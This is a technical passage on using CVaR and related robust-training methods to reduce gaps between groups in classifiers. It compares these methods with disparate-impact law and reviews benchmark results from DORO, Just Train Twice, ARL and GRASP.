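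The training data can't determine which α to use. CVaR is lowest at α = 1, so comparing its values across levels always favours training on the average loss. Generalisation bounds also favour large α. Atbir and colleagues trained small networks on four datasets with very unequal classes, using α from 0.01 to 0.9 and treating each class as a group. The bounds were tightest for large α, but those values did not give the best F-score, a measure of predictive quality that accounts for rare classes. As α changed, the classes' error rates moved closer together on some datasets and farther apart on others.

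A developer can instead fix a target share in advance, such as 10%, train classifiers at several values of α and compare their CVaR at 0.1 on new data. This makes the comparison fair, but the target still depends on a judgement about which groups are large enough to protect. Levy and colleagues recommend tuning the equivalent setting in chi-squared DRO on validation data. In their experiments they tuned for performance on the hardest subpopulation, which requires knowing which validation cases belong to it.

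Labelling only the validation data takes less work than labelling everything, but error rates for small groups are still hard to measure. Among 2,000 validation cases, a 5% group has about 100 members. If the classifier errs on 20% of them, the standard error of that rate is four percentage points, which may be larger than the difference in the group's error rate between two values of α.

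## Worst-case error compared with disparate impact

CVaR limits only losses, however accurately a developer estimates it. Disparate impact concerns decisions, such as who gets a job or a loan. For this reason, Li, Yao and colleagues distinguish their aim from disparate impact in *Alpha and Prejudice*, which proposes a way to train for the worst-off fraction without group labels. Lower worst-case error reduces disparate impact only under conditions that often don't hold.

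### Equal errors, unequal selection

Suppose an employer uses a classifier to choose among 200 applicants, 100 from each of two groups. Group A has 50 qualified applicants and group B has 20. In each group the classifier rejects five qualified people and accepts five unqualified ones, so its error rate is 10% in both. Williamson and Menon would call the classifier perfectly fair under zero-one loss, since both groups have the same mean loss. But it selects 50 people from A and only 20 from B. The ratio of the two selection rates is 0.4, half the 0.8 that US regulators have traditionally looked for. The errors also harm qualified applicants in B more, since they have a 25% chance of rejection, compared with 10% in A.

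Making the classifier more accurate does not solve the problem. A group's selection rate equals the share of its members who are qualified, minus the share wrongly rejected, plus the share wrongly accepted. The selection rate therefore differs from the qualified share by at most the group's error rate. As errors disappear, the selection rates approach 50% and 20%, and their ratio again approaches 0.4.

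In fact, this employer can reach 0.8 only by making mistakes. If neither group's error rate exceeds e, the highest possible ratio is

(0.2 + e) / (0.5 − e),

which reaches 0.8 when e is one ninth, or about 11%. Any classifier with lower error rates than that in both groups falls short. The table compares four classifiers, using zero-one loss and α = 0.5 for both kinds of CVaR.

| Classifier | Errors (A / B) | Selected (A / B) | Ratio | Individual-level CVaR | Group-level CVaR |
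|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five mistakes of each kind in each group | 10 / 10 | 50 / 20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| No mistakes | 0 / 0 | 50 / 20 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts 20 unqualified people from B | 0 / 20 | 50 / 40 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Rejects 12 qualified people from A, accepts 12 unqualified from B | 12 / 12 | 38 / 32 | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

The first and third classifiers have the same overall error rate, so their individual-level CVaR is equal at every α, although one has twice the other's ratio. Their group-level CVaR differs, but minimising it selects the classifier with the lower ratio.

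If both groups instead have the same share of qualified people, b, and neither group's error rate exceeds c, the ratio is at least (b − c)/(b + c). This is 0.8 or more whenever c is at most b/9, which is about 5.6% if half of each group is qualified and 2.2% if a fifth is. Lowering worst-case error can therefore prevent disparate impact caused by the classifier's mistakes, but not disparate impact caused by differences in the recorded outcomes. Preventing even the first kind requires reducing errors in the group that suffers them, and CVaR can fall while the gap in losses widens, as it did for the ten people.

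### The four-fifths rule and the burden of proof

The US Supreme Court established the theory of disparate impact in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. According to FindLaw's summary of the ruling, requirements that seem neutral but disadvantage minorities can be discriminatory even without intent, and employers must show that such requirements relate to the job.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and other federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (EEOC, 1978). If a racial, ethnic or sex group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact.

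The rule has exceptions. A smaller difference can count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small. If the employer had only ten applicants from each group and selected five and two, the ratio would still be 0.4, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 35% of the time. With 100 applicants in each group and the same selection rates, chance is not a plausible explanation.

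The guidelines require employers to keep records that show selection rates by group. If an employer has not kept these records and a group is underrepresented in the job, the agencies may infer adverse impact.

However, the employer may not need to know each applicant's group. Li and colleagues describe a survey method in which each person flips a coin, answers truthfully if it lands tails, and otherwise lets a second flip decide the answer. If a share β of people answer "female", the true share of women is about 2β − ½. Li and colleagues suggest using this estimate to choose α, but the same calculation can estimate a selection ratio. If 40% of applicants and 35% of those selected answer "female", women are about 30% of applicants and 20% of those selected, so their selection rate is about 58% of men's. The random answers add noise, so the estimate needs many applicants.

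Falling below four-fifths does not make a classifier unlawful. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination, and in 1991 Congress added a test for disparate impact, now in the U.S. Code. It divides the burden of proof between the two sides:

1. The person who complains must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If nobody can separate the parts of a decision process for analysis, the whole process counts as one practice.
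2. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the person who complains can still win by identifying an alternative with less disparate impact that serves the employer's needs and that the employer refuses to adopt.

Accuracy matters at the second step. The guidelines accept evidence that a selection procedure predicts important elements of job performance, so the employer in the example could defend the classifier by showing that it classifies 90% of applicants correctly. CVaR training could matter at the third step. A developer who trains classifiers at several values of α may find one that is about as accurate as the others but has a better selection ratio. The developer would have to compare selection rates by group to identify it.

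Title VII also prohibits employers from adjusting the scores of employment tests, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race or sex, even to raise a low ratio. This employer therefore could not produce the third classifier in the table by lowering the pass mark for group B. The law also does not require preferential treatment to correct an imbalance. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the city of New Haven violated Title VII by throwing out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. Group-blind CVaR training is probably safer in this respect.

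The European Union's equivalent is indirect discrimination. Under its Race Equality Directive of 2000, a neutral rule is unlawful if it would put people of some racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. The directive sets no numerical threshold like the four-fifths rule. As in the US, an accurate classifier may be justified despite unequal selection rates, but its accuracy does not remove the disadvantage.

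### Enforcement since April 2025

US federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law. On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. According to the White House fact sheet, it directs all agencies to give such enforcement low priority and to review pending cases. It also directs the Attorney General to repeal or amend the relevant rules under Title VI, which bans racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of civil-rights groups, responded that the order rests on a fundamental misunderstanding of the law.

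The EEOC stopped pursuing disparate-impact cases on 30 September 2025, according to Lexology Pro's *Uncertain future of disparate impact*. *The Death of Disparate Impact*, by the law firm Epstein Becker Green, reports that the agency argued that intentional discrimination is more egregious. Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that can contain "inherent biases".

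In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules without asking for public comment (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program). The Transportation Department did the same on 10 June 2026 (HR Law Watch, *Disparate Impact Theory Faces Further Federal Scrutiny*, 2026), and the Education Department followed in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). In August the Federal Trade Commission abandoned disparate impact cases, arguing that they exceed its authority and effectively require companies to make decisions based on race (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*).

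On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in an opinion for the EEOC that the agency's reading of Title VII, including the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, is unconstitutional. It said that unequal outcomes may help to "smoke out" intentional discrimination but cannot be a separate basis for liability. The Justice Department argues that the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race. This objection applies directly to a developer who adjusts a classifier until it reaches the required ratio.

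The federal personnel office, OPM, has since removed references to the guidelines from its hiring rules. By October 2026 the EEOC had sent a proposal to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. On 28 October the EEOC withdrew its 2012 guidance on employers' use of arrest and conviction records.

Group data may also become scarcer. In July the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by sex, race and job category. Companies have had to file these reports since 1966 (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*).

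None of these actions changes the statute. The June opinion lacks the force of law, and employers can still be liable for disparate impact under Title VII, as the law firm Crowell & Moring points out in *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). Many states have also been amending their own disparate-impact laws, according to Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape*. A hiring classifier with a ratio of 0.4 is therefore unlikely to prompt a federal investigation now, but rejected applicants can still sue.

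### Biased labels

The example so far assumes that the records of who is qualified are correct. Suppose instead that 40 people in group B are qualified, but biased managers recorded only 20 of them as qualified. The classifier with "no mistakes" then reproduces the managers' judgement. Its recorded error rate is zero, but it wrongly rejects 20% of group B. The classifier that accepts 20 more people from B makes no real mistakes if they are the 20 whom the managers misjudged, yet it has the highest group-level CVaR in the table.

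Individual-level CVaR training can make such bias worse. Suppose the features identify qualified people perfectly but reveal neither their group nor the managers' bias. The classifier then cannot distinguish between the 90 qualified people, 50 in A and 40 in B, of whom 70 are correctly recorded as qualified. Everyone else is correctly recorded as unqualified and is easy to predict. Minimising the mean cross-entropy gives all 90 a probability of 70/90, or 0.78, of being qualified. The employer would select all of them, which is correct and gives a ratio of 0.8.

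At α = 0.2, the tail contains 40 people, half of whom are the 20 the managers misjudged. As with random labelling errors, CVaR is therefore lowest when the classifier gives every qualified applicant in both groups a probability of 0.5.

The legal test has a similar weakness. If an employer validates a classifier against performance ratings from the same biased managers, the classifier will look job-related because it predicts their bias.

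### Minimax or parity

Minimising the error rate of the worst-off group is called a minimax objective. Li and colleagues justify it with Rawls's idea of giving priority to the worst off, which they say secures the consent of minorities. They also point out that the gap between any two groups' accuracies cannot exceed the worst-off group's error rate. If that group has 90% accuracy, no other group can be more than 10 percentage points ahead.

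An employer can also improve parity in selection rates just by making people worse off, but this does not improve the minimax objective. Starting from the classifier with no mistakes, the employer could achieve a perfect ratio by rejecting 30 qualified people from group A, leaving 20 selected from each group. This would help nobody in B, and it would raise the minimax objective from zero to 30%, the error rate in A.

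But strict priority for the worst off can be very expensive for everyone else. Take a population of 900 majority and 100 minority members, and two classifiers:

| Classifier | Majority errors | Minority errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 45 (5%) | 20 (20%) | 65 |
| Q | 162 (18%) | 19 (19%) | 181 |

The minimax objective selects Q, which makes one fewer error in the minority but 117 more in the majority. Q also reduces the error disparity from 15 points to one.

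Group-level CVaR can avoid this choice with a larger α. If groups are weighted by size, any α up to 0.1 leaves only the minority in the tail and selects Q. Above about 0.11, the tail includes enough of the majority to select P instead. Individual-level CVaR under zero-one loss selects P at any α above P's error rate of 6.5%, because P makes fewer mistakes overall.

More basically, the error rate may not measure how well off people are. Zero-one loss treats wrongly getting a job and wrongly being refused one as equally bad, but most applicants would rather get the job. The classifier that accepts 20 unqualified people from B gives that group its highest error rate in the table and also its largest number of jobs. A Rawlsian who measured well-being by jobs would prefer it to the classifier that makes no mistakes. Loans are less clear-cut, since borrowers who default can end up worse off than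 if the lender had refused them.

Supporters of parity can argue that it concerns who actually gets the jobs or loans. It also requires no record of who was qualified, which employers rarely have for the people they rejected, so it is a useful check when the records come from the decision-makers whose bias is in question. If fewer people in one group are qualified because of earlier discrimination, for example in schooling, even a perfectly accurate classifier will carry the effects of that discrimination into hiring. Equal selection rates would limit this.

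The choice between the two measures depends largely on how far the records can be trusted. Where the records are reliable and mistakes harm the people concerned, as in medical diagnosis, the minimax objective makes more sense, because equal selection rates would mean diagnosing some people wrongly. In hiring, the records often reflect earlier managers' opinions, so a low selection ratio is a good reason to examine them. US law has traditionally treated a low ratio similarly, as grounds for demanding a justification.

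### Parity constraints on tails

Developers can also apply CVaR to a classifier's scores instead of its losses and require the result to be similar across groups. Suh and Uryasev do this for logistic regression in *Fair Classification with Tail-Distribution Constraints*, a 2025 conference poster. They argue that equal selection rates are not enough when the consequences depend on how far a score exceeds the threshold, as in setting credit limits or assessing reoffending risk. Two groups might have the same share of people above the threshold even though one group's scores there are much higher.

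Their main tool is the buffered probability of exceedance, which inverts CVaR by giving the size of the tail that has a chosen mean. If the losses of the ten people in the earlier example were scores, 20% of them would be above 0.767, but the highest 30% would average 0.767, so the buffered probability at 0.767 would be 0.3. Equalising it across groups accounts for both how many people have high scores and how high those scores are.

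Suh and Uryasev fitted five versions of the model to COMPAS data on white and Black defendants, with a separate intercept for each group. The features were age, the number of prior offences and the existing COMPAS risk score.

| Version | What the gap compares | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the share above the threshold | Share above the threshold | 0.0025 |
| Penalty on the difference between groups | Share above the threshold | 0.0007 |
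| Limits on the CVaR of scores | Buffered probability | 0.0014 |
| Limits on CVaR, plus a penalty on one group's mean score | Buffered probability | 0.0000 |
| Limits on the buffered probability | Buffered probability | 0.0022 |

Suh and Uryasev report that accuracy fell only modestly. They also report that, for a given loss of accuracy, limiting the plain share or the buffered probability produced smaller gaps than two existing methods did.

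The tiny gaps are less impressive than they look because the poster mentions no separate test data, so they may only show that the software satisfied the constraints on the data used for fitting. The constraints also apply at one threshold, whereas Suh and Uryasev define parity as equality at every threshold. As printed, the first version limits how many white defendants can exceed the threshold and sets a minimum for Black defendants. These constraints would not reduce a gap in which Black defendants have the higher scores, as they usually do in COMPAS, so the group labels may be swapped in the poster.

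Unlike minimising the CVaR of losses, constraints of this kind act directly on disparate impact. But they require group labels, and giving each group its own intercept has the same effect as giving each its own cutoff. In a US hiring test, separate intercepts by race or sex would probably violate Title VII's ban on different cutoffs.

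## Controlled experiments on benchmark datasets

To test whether CVaR training narrows gaps between real groups, researchers train the same model on the same data with different objectives and compare the results on named groups. Most of the experiments below date from 2019 to 2022 and use networks that are small by current standards. All the experiments need group labels to measure the final gaps. Some also use the labels in training, and several use them to choose among finished models. This choice can affect the results more than the training objective does.

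### Training with group labels

In 2019 Williamson and Menon tested group-level CVaR on a synthetic dataset and on the Adult census income dataset, with men and women as the groups. They trained linear classifiers with tail sizes from 0.9 down to 0.1, using 100 random 80/20 train-test splits.

As the tail narrowed, the equality-of-opportunity gap fell, meaning that on the census data the classifier recognised high earners among men and women at more similar rates. The gap in the surrogate loss, which is all that the training targets, generally shrank as well. Accuracy, which Williamson and Menon measured by balanced error (the average of the error rates on the two classes), also fell.

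Williamson and Menon's objective counts both groups equally, so the worse-off group fills any tail of 0.5 or less, and the objective is the same at 0.1 as at 0.5. The effect should therefore come entirely from narrowing the tail from 0.9 to 0.5. On one of the splits, their method traded accuracy for fairness about as well as an existing method that constrains the gap between groups directly. They published charts without exact figures and called for more extensive experiments, but their results suggest that group-level CVaR can narrow a gap, with some loss of accuracy.

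Williamson and Menon also tried something close to individual-level CVaR, using as the "group" a census sampling weight that differs for almost everyone. The classifier's scores for the correct label were more alike across people with a tail of 0.1 than with a tail of 0.9. They expected this, but the pull towards uninformative predictions would produce the same result, and they give no accuracy figures for this test.

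### What the benchmarks count as a group

Experiments with individual-level CVaR mostly report worst-group accuracy, and their groups often combine a trait with the true label. In CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair, one group is blond men. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) measured accuracy in four such groups for a network trained on average loss. The group sizes come from Zhai and colleagues, who used the same photographs.

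| Group | Training photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Blond men | 1,387 | 47.2% |
| Blond women | 22,880 | 89.1% |
| Other men | 66,874 | 99.3% |
| Other women | 71,629 | 95.1% |

At these group sizes, the network errs on about 1.8% of men and 6.4% of women. The worst group is still blond men, who are so rare that errors on them hardly affect the error rate for men as a whole. Raising worst-group accuracy here means closing an equality-of-opportunity gap, the 42-point difference between men and women in how often the network recognises blond hair. Closing that gap could widen the difference between the sexes in overall error rate.

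The CivilComments dataset groups online comments by their true label (toxic or not) and the identities they mention, such as Black, Muslim or female. The groups do not depend on who wrote the comments.

### Plain CVaR and CVaR with trimming

*DORO*, by Zhai and colleagues, contains the most detailed test of individual-level CVaR and also introduces a version that discards the highest losses. They trained a small network on COMPAS, an image network (ResNet18) on 162,770 CelebA photographs and a language model (BERT) on 269,038 comments from CivilComments. Each classifier was a single network, not the random mixture of networks they later proposed.

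They measured accuracy on four overlapping groups in COMPAS (white people, people of other races, men and women) and 16 groups in each of the other datasets. The CelebA groups combined hair colour with sex, age, hair style and whether annotators had judged the person attractive. The table gives average accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, in percent.

| Dataset | Average-loss training | CVaR | CVaR with trimming |
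|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 69.3 / 68.8 | 68.5 / 68.2 | 69.4 / 69.1 |
| CelebA | 95.0 / 53.9 | 82.8 / 66.4 | 92.9 / 72.2 |
| CivilComments | 92.0 / 64.6 | 89.1 / 63.9 | 90.5 / 68.0 |

Plain CVaR helped the worst group only on CelebA, where it raised that group's accuracy by 12.5 points but lowered average accuracy by 12.2. Trimming raised the worst group's accuracy more and lowered average accuracy by only about two points.

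On COMPAS, there was almost no disparity to reduce. Under average-loss training, the worst group's accuracy was only half a point below the average, and no method changed that group's accuracy by more than about a point. Dividing the same data into finer groups might have revealed larger gaps.

On CivilComments, trimming raised worst-group accuracy by 3.4 points over average-loss training, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly (65.9% to 70.1% with trimming and 62.1% to 67.1% without). The interval for plain CVaR is almost nine points wide.

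Zhai and colleagues got similar results with chi-squared DRO. Without trimming, the method's worst-group accuracy was 67.3% on COMPAS, 67.8% on CelebA and 65.6% on CivilComments. Trimming raised all three by 0.6 to 1.9 percentage points.

### How trimming works

DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimisation) adds one step to the usual CVaR training loop. In each batch, it discards the fraction ε of cases with the highest losses before computing the CVaR of the remaining cases at level α.

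The method repeats the trimming on each batch using the current losses, so no case is discarded permanently. The developer chooses ε, which should be at least the true share of outliers.

Trimming works well for the ten people in the earlier example under the original classifier. With ε = 0.1, it discards the member of A whose loss is 0.9. The three members of B are then the worst third of the remaining nine people, so the trimmed CVaR equals B's mean loss of 0.60.

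But if the losses of 0.9 and 0.8 were swapped, trimming would discard a member of B. B's mean loss would be 0.63 and the trimmed CVaR would still be 0.60, so the trimmed CVaR would no longer be an upper bound on B's loss. Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering*, object more generally that trimming assumes outliers have higher losses than members of the minority. Where that is false, trimming discards the people the method is supposed to protect.

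Zhai and colleagues prove a weaker bound for the trimmed version. For any group of share α in the clean population, the mean loss is at most the larger of

3 × trimmed CVaR and (3σ/α) × √(ε/(1 − ε)),

where σ² is an upper limit on the mean squared loss. With σ = 1, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the second quantity is about 3, so the guarantee cannot go below that however successful the training is.

Another of their theorems concerns the classifier that minimises trimmed CVaR on contaminated data. If its mean squared loss on the clean population is at most σ², its ordinary CVaR there exceeds the lowest possible value by at most a constant times σ√ε. They also prove that, in general, no method can achieve a better rate.

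### Are outliers the cause?

To find out why plain CVaR did badly on COMPAS, Zhai and colleagues trained a network on average loss, deleted the 200 training cases with the highest losses, and retrained on the rest. After five rounds, 4,049 of the original 5,049 cases remained.

On the original data, CVaR and chi-squared DRO had lower accuracy than average-loss training, both on average and on the worst group, and their accuracy fluctuated between epochs (full passes through the data). On the reduced data, both methods became stable and accurate. The researchers then flipped 20% of the labels in the reduced data. This barely affected average-loss training, but CVaR and chi-squared DRO became inaccurate and unstable again.

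On the original data, accuracy fluctuated even though the CVaR loss fell steadily on both training and test cases. The instability therefore did not come from a failure to minimise the objective, and a developer who monitored only the loss would have missed it.

The flipping test is good evidence that wrong labels harm CVaR training more than average-loss training. The removal test is harder to interpret. It deleted a fifth of the data, and on COMPAS even good classifiers err on about 30% of people. Many of the deleted cases were therefore probably correctly labelled, but the features did not predict the person's behaviour. Such cases also harm CVaR training.

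The best settings for trimming on COMPAS were ε = 0.2 and α = 0.5. With these settings, each step ignores the hardest fifth of the batch and the easiest two fifths and trains on the rest, so it no longer trains on the worst-off.

Much less trimming was enough on CelebA. The best ε was 0.005, which discards two photographs from each batch of 400. Zhai and colleagues conjecture that about 0.5% of the dataset is noise. Trimming at this level raised worst-group accuracy from 49.9% to 72.2% at α = 0.2. However, an average batch contains only three or four blond men, so some of the discarded photographs may have been of them.

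### Unstable training and the choice of α

On CelebA, Zhai and colleagues also measured how much each network's test accuracy varied between epochs. The table gives standard deviations in percentage points, with α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01.

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.7 | 8.6 |
| CVaR | 11.5 | 21.5 |
| CVaR with trimming | 4.0 | 16.8 |

Worst-group accuracy depends heavily on when training stops. The researchers saved the network after each of 30 epochs, and these versions differed greatly. They kept the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data.

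The best tail size, α, was also far above the smallest group's share of the data, which is the recommended maximum in theory. In CelebA, the smallest group is blond men, who make up about 0.8% of the training data. When Zhai and colleagues varied α with ε fixed at 0.01, worst-group accuracy with trimming was highest at α = 0.25 and declined at 0.3. Their main results used 0.1 for plain CVaR and 0.2 with trimming. At α = 0.25, the upper bound on the mean loss of blond men is about 30 times CVaR, which is so loose that something else must explain the improvement.

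Noise may explain why a smaller α did worse. If 0.5% of the photographs are outliers with very high losses, they fill more than half of a tail the size of the smallest group.

Liu and colleagues got their best results for plain CVaR on CelebA with α = 0.00852, which is exactly the share of blond men in the training data and far below the α = 0.1 that Zhai and colleagues used. The accuracies were still close. Liu and colleagues reported 64.4% for the worst group and 82.5% on average, compared with 66.4% and 82.8% for Zhai and colleagues.

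### Choosing a model without group labels

Training in these experiments did not use group labels, but Zhai and colleagues used those in the validation data to choose α, ε and the final epoch. They call this an "oracle strategy" because a developer without group labels cannot follow it.

In an appendix, they chose the epoch on CelebA again, this time without labels. They tried keeping the network with the highest average validation accuracy, and keeping the one with the lowest CVaR. The table shows worst-group test accuracy in percent, with α = 0.2 for every method except average-loss training.

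| Training | Chosen with group labels | Highest average accuracy | Lowest CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 53.9 | 45.8 | 44.8 |
| CVaR | 49.9 | 39.3 | 38.7 |
| CVaR with trimming | 72.2 | 45.4 | 39.8 |
| Chi-squared DRO | 63.4 | 20.7 | 21.4 |
| Chi-squared DRO with trimming | 65.4 | 22.1 | 29.8 |

When models were selected using group labels, trimmed CVaR beat average-loss training by 18 points. Without labels, average-loss training was best under either selection rule, although its lead over trimmed CVaR was tiny when selection used average accuracy. Selecting by trimmed CVaR did not help either. Even this comparison favoured trimming, because α and ε had already been set using group labels.

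Zhai and colleagues argue that other methods might still outperform average-loss training if someone found a better rule for selecting models. But they also point out that for any selection rule that ignores groups, there are some groups for which it does no better than picking the model with the highest average accuracy. This follows from the earlier result on zero-one loss, and it means that a better rule needs assumptions about what the groups are like.

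Liu and colleagues found a similar dependence on labels. When they tuned CVaR training for average rather than worst-group accuracy, its worst-group accuracy fell from 75.9% to 62.0% on Waterbirds and from 64.4% to 36.1% on CelebA. Tuning for average accuracy usually selected networks with weaker regularisation and more training epochs. This fits the earlier theory that reweighting loses its effect as a network comes to fit every training case.

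### Just Train Twice

Liu and colleagues used CVaR as a baseline for their method, Just Train Twice (JTT), which also concentrates on badly predicted cases. JTT trains a network on average loss for a limited number of epochs and lists the training cases the network misclassifies. It then trains a second network on the full dataset, with every listed case repeated a fixed number of times. The list stays fixed throughout this second stage, whereas CVaR training recalculates which cases are in the tail at every step.

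The comparison used four datasets: CelebA, CivilComments, Waterbirds and MultiNLI. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and the groups depend on whether the second sentence contains a negation. The comparison also included group DRO, which minimises the highest loss among the named groups and needs group labels for all the training data. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

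| Dataset | Average-loss training | CVaR | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 | 75.9 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.2 | 64.4 | 81.1 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 | 68.0 | 72.6 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 57.4 | 60.5 | 69.3 | 69.9 |

Liu and colleagues calculated that JTT closed 75% of the gap between average-loss training and group DRO. The same calculation gives 21% for CVaR. Most of CVaR's improvement came from CelebA, where average accuracy fell by 13 points.

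The CivilComments results warrant caution. Liu and colleagues note that simply balancing toxic and non-toxic comments in training does about as well on this dataset as group DRO. Their average-loss baseline also had a worst-group accuracy of 57.4%, compared with 64.6% for Zhai and colleagues' baseline on the same 16 groups. That difference is larger than any effect of plain CVaR in either experiment.

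To explain why JTT did so much better, Liu and colleagues examined which cases each method emphasised. In Waterbirds, waterbirds on land backgrounds make up about 1% of the training data. They made up 19% of JTT's list, which included nearly nine tenths of them. Their share of CVaR's tail, at the best α of 0.2, fluctuated between 1% and 10%, and at times the tail contained only a fifth of them.

On CelebA, the CVaR tail had as many places as there were blond men in the training data, but it included only 13% of them, and other people filled the remaining 87% of places. JTT's list had a similarly low share of blond men, 9%, but it was so much longer that it included 95% of them.

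A further test on Waterbirds supports the idea that the changing tail is part of the problem. The researchers updated JTT's list during the second round of training, which makes the method more like CVaR, and retuned the other settings each time. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% with updates every 50 epochs, 86.8% with updates every 30, 72.1% with updates every 20 and 77.1% with updates every 10. The exact cases on the list mattered much less than the groups they came from, since replacing each case with a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points.

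JTT also needs group labels for tuning. When Liu and colleagues tuned it for average accuracy instead, its worst-group accuracy dropped to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. But it needs few labels. On Waterbirds, 119 labelled validation photographs were enough to reach 86.9%, though halving that number reduced the result to 76.0%. On CelebA, 993 were enough. For a developer who can label a small sample, JTT is a considerably better option than plain CVaR.

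### Weights that follow a simple rule

Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, tried to solve the outlier problem by restricting which cases a method can single out. Their method, ARL, alternates between training a classifier and training an adversary, which uses each case's features and true label to assign high weights where it predicts the classifier will do badly. In their experiments, the adversary was a linear model, so it could give more weight to a whole region of the data, such as high earners whose features resemble those of low earners, but could not single out one mislabelled person.

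Each case's weight is 1 plus the ratio of the adversary's output for that case to its average output. Every case therefore has a weight of at least 1, unlike in CVaR training.

Lahoti and colleagues removed sex and race from the data and tuned every method in the table for overall performance, without using group labels. This makes their test more realistic than the ones on CelebA. Their baseline was Hashimoto and colleagues' chi-squared DRO, a close relative of CVaR. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The table shows the worst group's AUC, then the mean over all groups. LSAC is a dataset on law-school admissions.

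| Dataset | Average-loss training | Chi-squared DRO | ARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.867 / 0.891 | 0.869 / 0.908 | 0.881 / 0.915 |
| LSAC | 0.790 / 0.813 | 0.683 / 0.710 | 0.798 / 0.820 |
| COMPAS | 0.674 / 0.730 | 0.616 / 0.678 | 0.658 / 0.727 |

Chi-squared DRO raised the worst group's AUC only slightly on the census data and lowered it considerably on the other two datasets. Setting its parameter as Hashimoto and colleagues had recommended gave the worst group an even lower AUC on all three (0.843, 0.638 and 0.572). ARL helped the worst group on the first two datasets but not on COMPAS. The comparison covered only neural networks, not tree-based models.

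Helping the worst group did not always narrow the gap. On the census data, ARL raised the worst group's AUC by 0.014 but the mean over groups by 0.024, so the worst group fell further behind the mean. Lahoti and colleagues accept this because they chose a minimax objective over parity. A competing method that penalises differences between groups kept the gap in false positive rates between the sexes at 0.02 to 0.05, but lowered the worst group's AUC on the census data to 0.835.

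ARL can help only groups that can be identified to some extent from the features and labels. To test this, Lahoti and colleagues trained a linear model to predict race. Its accuracy was 90% on the census data and 94% on LSAC, where ARL helped, but 61% on COMPAS, where it did not. However, about 86% of the people in the census data are white, so 90% is at best slightly better than always guessing "white". The pattern also does not hold for sex, which the model predicted much more accurately on COMPAS (78%) than on LSAC (58%).

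They also flipped a share of the labels in the census data at random, with α = 0.2 for chi-squared DRO. While fewer than 20% of the labels were wrong, DRO and ARL did about equally well for women. Above 20%, DRO's performance dropped sharply and ARL's dropped less. The theory predicts trouble for DRO at roughly this point, because once a fifth of the labels are wrong, those cases fill the whole 0.2 tail if they all have high losses, and correctly labelled people are left out.

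### Later tests without group labels

Zeng and colleagues reran trimmed CVaR without group labels in the validation data, choosing settings by overall performance. They also contaminated copies of two datasets. They flipped 5% of the labels in the synthetic dataset, and in Waterbirds they flipped 2% of the labels and distorted another 3% of the images. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

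| Dataset | Average-loss training | CVaR with trimming |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Synthetic, contaminated | 53.3 | 60.0 |
| Waterbirds | 60.8 | 58.9 |
| Waterbirds, contaminated | 52.5 | 66.4 |
| COMPAS | 47.1 | 47.1 |
| CivilComments | 46.6 | 49.1 |

Trimmed CVaR made little difference except where Zeng and colleagues had added outliers. The 14-point gain on contaminated Waterbirds is large, but they give no margins of error. Every worst-group figure for the contaminated synthetic data is a multiple of one fifteenth, so the gain there may come from a single test case.

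The COMPAS figures are far below the roughly 69% that Zhai and colleagues reported because Zeng and colleagues divided the same data into 12 groups, by race, sex and whether the person reoffended. With this finer division, the gap between the average and the worst group was about 20 points, and trimmed CVaR did not narrow it.

GRASP is designed to distinguish minorities from outliers. It trains a classifier on average loss, then calculates how the parameters would have to change to fit each case better. Members of a group that the classifier fits poorly tend to require similar changes, so they form a cluster, while an outlier usually requires a change unlike any other case's. GRASP discards the isolated cases and uses the clusters as group labels in group DRO.

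GRASP raised worst-group accuracy to 68.5% on clean Waterbirds but reached only 47.4% on COMPAS. Its worst-group and average accuracies on contaminated Waterbirds are identical to those on CivilComments to four digits. One competing method shows the same duplication, so the column for one of these two datasets probably contains a copying error.

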